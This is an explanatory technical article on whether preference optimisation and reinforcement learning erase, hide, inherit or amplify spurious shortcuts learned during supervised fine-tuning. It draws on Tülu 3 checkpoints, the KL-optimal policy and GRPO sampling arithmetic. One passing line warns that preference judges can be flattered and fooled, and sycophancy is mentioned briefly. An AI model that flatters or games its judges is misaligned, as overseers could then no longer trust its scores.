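# Do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning remove shortcuts learned in supervised fine-tuning?

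## Training stages, shortcuts and how persistence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. In pretraining, developers fit the network to a very large body of text. Post-training then makes it useful as an assistant, usually in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which of them become more likely.

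Supervised fine-tuning often teaches unintended habits. If the example answers tend to contain code when the question uses formal words, the trained model may write code for anyone who writes formally. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then train the same network further with different data and a different kind of signal, which might remove the habit, leave it unchanged or make it worse. To find out which, we need to know fairly precisely what each stage trains on, and we need a test that works at several points during training.

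### What each stage trains on

Few developers publish their post-training data. Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented exception. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from the end of every stage. The models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but newer pipelines still use most of the same parts.

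Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pretrained. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining for a later open model family from the institute that made Tülu 3. Those models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of existing text, including crawled web data and academic PDFs, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. The only training target is the next token of the text. The second set deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a model can pick up some of an assistant's habits before supervised fine-tuning.

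Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers. It raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. It treats every answer as correct, whatever the model would have written itself. Tülu 3's SFT data contain 939,344 prompts from 19 datasets, including 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, 107,276 examples from one coding dataset, about 220,000 maths problems that GPT-4o wrote, and 10,983 requests that a model ought to decline or question. Where a person or a leading model had already written an answer, Lambert and colleagues generally kept it. GPT-4o wrote most of the rest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to a set of Python problems, and the team hand-wrote answers to two dozen fixed questions.

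Preference optimisation needs two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. To build the pairs for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected answers to each prompt from four models drawn at random from a pool. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) version of Tülu 3 was trained on 271,409 such pairs.

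In some of those pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint. Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current model produced, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere. SFT on other people's answers is off-policy. Tülu 3's DPO stage uses both kinds of answers, but most are off-policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same kind of comparison but adds a step. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that scores preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the language model drifts from a reference copy, usually the SFT checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues tried this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average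 results were slightly below DPO's, and a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, so they kept DPO. Both methods rely on the preferences of a person or of a model imitating one, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns practitioners that such judges can be flattered and fooled.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. Tülu 3's last stage used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school maths problems, 7,500 harder ones, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The model wrote an answer, and the program compared the final number with the known solution or tested the constraint. A pass earned 10 points and a failure none. Apart from a deduction for answers that never finish, nothing else affected the score, so a correct solution earned its 10 points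 with or without an odd closing phrase.

Tülu 3 used PPO here too. Many later pipelines use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm scores each relative to the others. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues note in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) that GRPO makes progress only when at least one answer in the group is correct. GRPO therefore depends on what the model can already produce after SFT.

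### How current pipelines differ

According to Kang and colleagues, developers typically train reasoning models with SFT, then an optional DPO stage, then RLVR, and companies often assign SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams. *What Broke & Why* reports that practitioners often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable results. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the SFT answers for reasoning models now open with long worked reasoning, which developers typically take from stronger models or generate automatically.

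*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the "Think" version of Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and that its reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. For a large share of the Olmo 3 family's preference pairs, a strong model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Another variant, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the pretrained model.

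The order of the stages also varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that goes through SFT, then RLVR, then DPO, and in its smaller version a short final stage based on a published charter of values. Its DPO is "online", meaning that the current model writes 12 answers to each prompt, another model scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. Stages that share a name can have quite different effects. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, offline DPO moved the score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction following, from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to on-policy training.

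Other developers blur the boundaries between stages. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that mixes reward models with automatic checks. This stage follows on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a stronger teacher supplies a target for every token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the use of several teachers for this distillation, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models and combining them into one. SFT can also come after reinforcement learning, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), where two SFT stages sit between earlier reinforcement learning and a final reinforcement learning run. SFT datasets have grown too, and the one in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has 9.01 million samples, nearly ten times as many as Tülu 3's. A result about one DPO stage with mostly off-policy pairs may therefore not carry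 over to a pipeline that shares only the names of its stages.

### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut is a learned link between a surface feature of the prompt, called the cue, and a behaviour that the cue does not justify. For example, a chatbot might give ordinary advice when asked "How should we split the chores?" but write a Python program when asked "Could you elucidate how we might apportion the household chores?", even though the two requests differ only in vocabulary. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a link of this kind between formal wording and code in Tülu 3.

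Their explanation starts with how developers assemble SFT data. Developers combine chunks that each teach a different behaviour, such as coding, refusal or arithmetic. Each chunk also has its own incidental style, because one group of people wrote it or one model generated it from a template, so style predicts behaviour in the combined data. The model can lower its training error by using any feature of the prompt that helps predict the example answer, whether or not that feature is a sensible basis for the answer. If formal prompts come mostly from the coding chunk, formality helps predict a coding answer, and the data contain few formal requests for household advice that would weaken this association.

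The ablations in Tülu 3, training runs that each leave out one part of the data, fit this account. They suggest that a whole behaviour can depend largely on one part. When Lambert and colleagues dropped the safety datasets, the 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely moved. When they dropped the synthetic datasets that GPT-4o had written in the voices of invented personas, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. A model that learns a behaviour mainly from one source will tend to pick up that source's quirks too.

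Xu and colleagues checked the answers in RSRCC, one of the image datasets used to train Apertus 1.5, and found that 97.6% of its 52,944 yes-or-no answers were "yes". Among its four-option questions, the answer was B for 54.3% and D for 0.1%. In another dataset, SpatialSense, "yes" and "no" were exactly balanced. A model could learn to answer "yes" to any question that resembles RSRCC's yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues caution that a lopsided dataset does not by itself prove an effect on the trained model.

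Researchers have studied shortcuts in image and text classifiers for years. In those tasks the right feature is usually well defined. For example, an image classifier should recognise a cow by the animal itself, whether it stands on grass or sand. Murray and colleagues argue that the right feature is less clearly defined in post-training. The data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. Even ten thousand examples of justified refusal do not establish which slightly alarming questions a model should answer.

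### Four fates and a test that separates them

A later training stage may *inherit* a shortcut unchanged, *erase* it so that the behaviour is gone even when the cue is present, *hide* it so that the behaviour disappears from ordinary prompts but still follows the cue, or *amplify* it.

To tell these apart, researchers can rewrite each question in a set to add the cue, count how often the behaviour appears in both versions, and subtract. Murray and colleagues do this at Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. We could do the same for the chores example, using a large set of everyday questions for which code is never a sensible answer, each in a plain and a formal wording. The numbers for this example are invented.

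| Checkpoint | Code in answers, formal wording | Code in answers, plain wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| After a later stage that inherits | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| After a later stage that erases | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| After a later stage that hides | 58% | 2% | 56 points |
| After a later stage that amplifies | 85% | 22% | 63 points |

After SFT, the model also shows the habit on some plainly worded questions, so a later stage can hide it there. The difference between the formal and plain rates summarises how strongly the cue steers the model, but it has to be read alongside both rates. The difference grows if a later stage hides the habit, which lowers the plain rate, or amplifies it, which raises the formal rate. If a later stage spread the habit to every prompt, giving 60% in both columns, the difference would be zero even though nothing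 had been erased.

A developer who tests only plainly worded questions would see the rate fall from 20% to 2% whether the stage erased the shortcut or hid it. A broader benchmark hardly helps if the cue is rare. If 10 of 1,000 questions are formal, a model whose shortcut was erased would give about 20 answers containing code, and one whose shortcut was hidden would give about 26. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much.

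Real averages hide larger changes than this. The average score of Tülu 3's 8B model rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR, while its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then 85.5. The average after SFT is also a poor guide to later performance. In one set of runs with an 8B Llama 3 model, Kang and colleagues found that the maths score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the maths score after reinforcement learning.

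One weakness of the with-and-without test is that its result can depend on which version of the cue is used. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to confirm a simple sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A tester who had tried only the second wording would have concluded that the habit did not exist. A low rate with the cue is therefore evidence of erasure only for the versions tested.

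The text around a question also affects the measurement. Murray and colleagues found that putting other exchanges before a question, even unrelated ones, weakened a shortcut in Tülu 3. A checkpoint tested with a longer preamble than its predecessor could therefore appear to have lost a shortcut it still had. Adding the cue can also make a question harder or stranger in itself. To check for this with one of their cues, they gave the rewritten questions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer. Its performance hardly dropped, which suggested that the drop in Tülu 3 came from its training data rather than the rewriting.

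Outsiders can run the test stage by stage only where developers release the intermediate checkpoints. Besides Tülu 3, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Even then, a change between two checkpoints shows only what a stage did to one starting model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that each stage begins from the previous stage's output, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. It therefore compares five training routes (SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and all three with DPO and GRPO in either order), which requires training new models.

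## What the training objectives predict

Every post-training method adjusts the network's weights to raise or lower an objective. If we work out which behaviour is best by that objective, we can predict what a training stage should do to a shortcut before looking at any trained model. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the best behaviour, and the predicted effect on the shortcut depends mainly on whether the reward penalises, ignores or favours it. Actual training can fall well short of this prediction, because the model has to happen to produce the better answer and the prompts have to contain the shortcut's cue.

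### The four objectives

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and answers in the dataset $D$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 90% of the formally worded prompts in $D$ have code in their answers, and nothing else about the prompts helps predict which ones do, the best-fitting model writes code for 90% of formal prompts.

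Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Now $D$ contains only prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answers are sampled from the model being trained. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. For one prompt, the KL divergence is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their distributions diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

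GRPO pursues this objective with small groups of samples. A recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt, and these earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each reward becomes an advantage, which measures how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

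*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, then maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad u_{i,t} = \min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the contribution of the $t$-th token of answer $i$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average contribution, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch can change the model. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. An odd closing phrase therefore becomes more likely when it follows a correct solution and less likely when it follows a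 wrong one, and the two effects roughly cancel if the phrase is unrelated to correctness. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and $\beta = 0.04$. Some later recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the KL term.

DPO needs no sampling during training. Let $c(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$, that is, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO minimises

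$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{c(y_w)}{c(y_l)}\Big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from the KL-penalised objective above, so under their assumptions the two methods have the same best policy. (A policy is a model's full set of answer probabilities.)

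### The best policy under a KL penalty

To find that policy, take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

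where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

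For two kinds of answer, $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose that when the cue is present, the SFT model takes the shortcut 90% of the time and gives the intended kind of answer 10% of the time, so the odds of an intended answer are 1 to 9. If the reward is 1 point higher for the intended answer and $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, which raises the probability of an intended answer to about 23%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ and the probability rises above 99.9%.

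| How the reward treats the shortcut | Shortcut rate at $\beta = 1$ | Shortcut rate at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises it by 1 point | 77% | 0.04% |
| Ignores it | 90% | 90% |
| Favours it by 1 point | 96% | 99.9995% |

Of the four fates, these rows correspond to erasing (if the penalty is large enough relative to $\beta$), inheriting and amplifying. The effect depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$, so a 10-point gap at $\beta = 1$ has the same effect as a 1-point gap at $\beta = 0.1$.

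The KL term makes a common habit harder to remove than a rare one. If the reference model gives the intended answer only 10% of the time, moving all the probability to that answer adds a penalty of $\beta\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.3\beta$ and raises the average reward by 0.9. This change improves the objective at $\beta = 0.1$ but worsens it at $\beta = 1$. Removing a habit that appears only 10% of the time would add a penalty of only about $0.1\beta$. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same asymmetry as a drawback, because this form of the KL term penalises the model for writing answers that are unlikely under the reference, but not for losing acceptable answers that the reference would sometimes have given.

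In RLVR the reward usually depends on correctness, so it favours or penalises a shortcut only indirectly. Suppose the SFT model uses a shortcut for 90% of its answers to a maths problem, and that shortcut answers are right 30% of the time and intended answers 60% of the time. Correct shortcut answers then make up $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$ of the SFT model's output, and correct intended answers $0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%$. When $\beta$ is small, $\pi^*$ produces almost only correct answers, in the same proportions as the SFT model, so the shortcut still accounts for 82% of them despite being half as reliable. This calculation assumes that the model can learn, for each prompt separately, which of its answers are right. A model that cannot predict this in advance can raise its score only by using the more reliable approach more often, so RLVR could then remove the shortcut.

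### Why a worse fit to the SFT data does not reveal a shortcut's fate

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to prove that SFT and reinforcement learning interfere with each other. The proof assumes that the SFT model matches the frequencies in its data exactly, that reinforcement learning reaches $\pi^*$, and that both stages draw their prompts from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the SFT loss after reinforcement learning equals the loss before it plus a non-negative constant.

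If the SFT model already fits the data as well as any model can, changing its probabilities can only make the fit worse. The constant is the average KL divergence from the SFT model to the new one, and it is zero when the reward is the same for every answer the SFT model might give to a prompt.

We cannot use the theorem to determine whether a shortcut survives, because the SFT loss rises whether reinforcement learning erases the shortcut or amplifies it. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, the loss rises by about 6.7 when the reward penalises the shortcut and by about 0.9 when the reward favours it. The loss would also rise if the model merely stopped using the phrasing of the example answers.

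Niu and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with a task that asks whether an English sentence is grammatical. After two passes of SFT, they ran GRPO with a reward of +1 for the right label and −1 otherwise. The SFT loss on test data jumped as soon as GRPO began and eventually exceeded the original model's loss. They also proved that, in the reverse order, SFT lowers the reward that reinforcement learning had reached. The proof assumes that the reward was at a peak and that SFT moves the model at least some minimum distance away from it, so the assumptions almost guarantee a drop. In the reverse-order experiment, the average reward fell to 0.343, below the original model's 0.385.

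### When the model never samples the better answer

We can quantify how much GRPO depends on what the model already produces after SFT. Suppose the reward is 1 for the intended answer and 0 for the shortcut, and the model gives the shortcut with probability $p$. All $G$ answers in a group are then of the same kind, and so receive the same reward, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) derives this formula for right and wrong answers.

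| Shortcut rate | Groups of 8 with both kinds of answer | Groups of 64 with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

If every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute no gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights). *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) calls this gradient starvation. *ExTra* (2026) points out that a KL penalty would still act on such a group. That would not help remove a shortcut learned in SFT, because the penalty pulls the model back towards the SFT checkpoint, which already has the shortcut.

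A single intended answer can have a large effect when it is sampled. In a group with one intended answer and seven shortcut answers, the intended answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Later groups are then slightly more likely to contain an intended answer, so progress can speed up once it starts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that a shortcut used 99.9% of the time will fall to about 4%. With groups of eight, however, only about one group in 125 would initially contain an intended answer, so a short run may end before the shortcut has declined much.

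Groups without contrast are common in real training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a maths run in which 60.7% of the groups were all correct or all wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that 85% of GRPO groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. Both figures concern correctness rather than shortcuts, but the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that the reward penalises. Longer SFT can therefore make a shortcut harder to remove if it raises the shortcut's rate from 90% towards 99.9%.

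Many pipelines now discard these groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full, a technique from *DAPO* (2025). This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. If the model almost always takes a penalised shortcut on a prompt, every answer in a group will usually be wrong, so this filter would usually remove the prompts on which the model needs correcting. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes comparing each reward with a fixed threshold instead of the group's mean. Training then still makes the failed answers less likely when every answer in a group fails.

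Reward models give graded scores, so exact ties are rare in RLHF. But if all eight answers take the shortcut, their scores differ because of other qualities, such as length or clarity, and comparing them gives no information about the shortcut. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly argues that although a language model gives nearly every possible answer some probability above zero, many correct answers are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. The formula multiplies even these tiny probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, but training can do this only for answers that the model writes.

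### When later prompts never contain the cue

The KL-penalised objective is an average over the prompts in the reinforcement learning dataset, so the formula describes the best behaviour on those prompts only. If a model stored its behaviour for each prompt separately, as in a lookup table, and no training prompt contained the cue, its shortcut rate on prompts with the cue would stay at 90%, no matter how heavily the reward penalised the shortcut on other prompts. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt usually changes its behaviour on others, but the objective does not determine the size or direction of that change.

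A later training stage can hide a shortcut. Suppose the reinforcement learning prompts include many plainly worded household questions and no formal ones, and the reward penalises unnecessary code. A model that never writes code for household questions would get full marks. So would a model that writes it only when the questions are formally worded, and this second model is closer to the SFT checkpoint.

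A KL penalty does not guarantee that a shortcut will survive on prompts that are not used in training, because the penalty is computed on the same prompts as the reward. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that a penalty on current prompts can prevent a model from forgetting useful behaviour only when those prompts are sufficiently similar to the old ones.

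If the cue occurs in only a few training prompts, few groups can show the shortcut, and only some of those will contain both the shortcut and the intended answer. Suppose that 1% of the prompts contain the cue in a set the size of Tülu 3's, which has 29,946 prompts. One pass with groups of eight responses would give about 170 groups containing both answers if the shortcut rate is 90%, and about two if it is 99.9%.

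### How fixed pairs change the prediction for DPO

DPO avoids part of the sampling problem. Rafailov and colleagues show that training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model ranks them relative to the reference. The model and the reference are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that contrasts an intended answer with a shortcut answer therefore gets the same initial weight as any other, even if the model would have taken the shortcut 999 times out of 1,000.

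To recover $\pi^*$, Rafailov and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. A reward gap of 1 in favour of the intended answer then means that judges choose it in 73% of comparisons. A 50–50 split means the reward ignores the shortcut. If judges prefer the shortcut, the gap is negative and DPO should amplify the shortcut. When the judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so $\beta$ has no finite gap to balance and the result depends on when training stops.

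DPO is limited to learning from the comparisons in its dataset. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both answers, so its shortcuts can appear in the data. But if the model uses a shortcut 90% of the time, only 18% of random pairs contain one answer that uses it and one that doesn't, and in 81% both answers use it. Because the pairs are fixed, the share of mixed pairs does not increase as the model changes.

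Other models wrote the answers in some preference pairs, including many of Olmo 3's. If none of those models had the shortcut, no pair would train against it. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair, so it does not determine the probability of any other answer, including the shortcut answer that the trained model would have written. A mostly off-policy DPO stage could therefore weaken or strengthen a shortcut that is absent from its data, and we cannot predict which from the objective alone.

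### A model small enough to check

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which both the shortcut and its correction can be defined exactly. Planning here means finding a route through 100 points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a target, the model has to write a valid path one point at a time. The SFT data contain ten random valid paths for each start-target pair used in training, and about 80% of the possible pairs appear only in the test.

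The proofs assume that the model's next step depends only on the current point and the target. The best SFT model then selects each next point exactly as often as it followed that pair of current point and target in the data. If a pair never occurred, any choice fits equally well. SFT therefore learns which points tend to appear together, but does not learn that a route from A to B and another from B to C make a route from A to C. This is the same mechanism as in the formal-wording example.

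Wang and colleagues then studied policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. With a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 for an invalid one and no KL penalty, each update is the same as SFT on the valid paths the model has just written. The probability of invalid steps on the training pairs falls towards zero, as the formula predicts for a penalised shortcut. The model can also discover valid paths missing from the SFT data. In their experiments with a one-layer network, every version of policy gradient raised test accuracy, while further SFT on the original data lowered it.

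Their analysis shows that the formula can fail without a KL penalty. The formula predicts that a reward that ignores the difference between equally valid paths will leave their proportions unchanged, but the variety of the model's answers kept shrinking even after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model wrote a single path for each pair. Random sampling slightly favours one path, the model then writes it more often, and the advantage compounds. A shortcut that the reward ignores may likewise drift from 90% to nearly 100% or, less probably, to nearly 0%. The prediction that it stays at 90% is safest with a KL penalty.

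### Whether reinforcement learning also preserves bad habits

On-policy reinforcement learning seems to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Scores on these benchmarks barely changed after GRPO but fell substantially after SFT, most sharply in the maths experiment.

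The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. To study the relationship with less compute, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that network. They also calculated which correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning in this setting came from the answers it trained on.

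A further comparison on the chemistry task points to on-policy data as the cause. GRPO and a simpler method, in which the model imitates its own correct answers, both preserved old abilities. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs without a reference model, did not. Learning from bad examples therefore does not explain why some methods forget less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. It found that SFT on answers from the initial model was not enough, but refreshing the answers every epoch (pass through the data) substantially reduced forgetting. DPO may lack this protection when its pairs date from the start of the stage.

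The theoretical explanation is that policy gradient repeatedly samples answers, keeps the correct ones and makes the model more like them. Of all policies that are always correct, the one closest to the current model in KL divergence is the current model with its wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. This policy is also the limit of $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a finite set of answers, a pass-or-fail reward and a family of policies with a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

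This argument applies equally to good and bad habits. If two answers are equally correct and one contains an unwanted habit, the policy closest to the SFT checkpoint keeps both in the same proportions as before. Similarly, if GRPO on maths preserves a model's general knowledge, as the finding about unrelated benchmarks suggests, we would expect it to preserve a habit of writing code for formally worded household questions, which are just as remote from the training prompts. However, the theorem applies only to habits that appear in fully rewarded answers, so training should still remove a habit that reliably lowers reward on the prompts it covers.

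Shenfeld and colleagues measured only the loss of useful abilities, so their experiments do not test this inference. The closest test is in the path-finding study, where Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty kept more variety in the answers but lowered training accuracy. It preserved some of the SFT model's invalid steps along with its range of valid paths. This is direct evidence that staying close to a flawed model keeps some of its flaws, though it comes from a one-layer network and concerns an explicit penalty rather than on-policy training's natural tendency to stay close to the starting model.

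*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models an old and a new behaviour as two bell-shaped distributions. In this model, SFT on only new examples drives the share of the old behaviour to zero. An idealised form of reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but only because its target explicitly includes a share for it. For an unwanted habit, we would need to know whether the target includes such a share, which depends on the reward. The model also has no prompts, so it cannot represent a habit that disappears in general but survives when a particular cue is present. It suggests that further SFT on clean answers could remove an old habit more thoroughly than reinforcement learning would, at least on prompts like those in the new data.

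The results on useful skills may not carry over to shortcuts, for two reasons. First, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities, and more of the internal components behind them, than one trained with SFT, even though its outputs had moved further in KL divergence. Closeness in outputs may therefore not be what protects old behaviour. Second, general knowledge and coding ability come largely from pretraining on trillions of tokens, whereas a shortcut may rest on a few thousand SFT examples. Shortcuts could therefore be easier to remove than the theorems suggest, since the theorems cover only how often the starting model shows a behaviour, not how it was learned.

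## Shortcuts tracked through the checkpoints of released models

Tülu 3's released checkpoints allow a direct test of these predictions. Murray and colleagues tracked three of its shortcuts from SFT through DPO to RLVR. The effects grew or shrank unpredictably, but generally did not disappear. Three shortcuts from one pipeline are a small sample. Other researchers have tracked sycophancy and loss of variety through the checkpoints of related models. Much of the effect is also present after SFT in those models, although DPO sometimes adds a lot.

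### Finding a shortcut and tracing it to the data

The with-and-without test works only for a cue that someone already suspects. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, because any feature of a prompt might be the cue. Murray and colleagues built SURF, a tool that searches for unknown shortcuts using only prompts and the model's answers.

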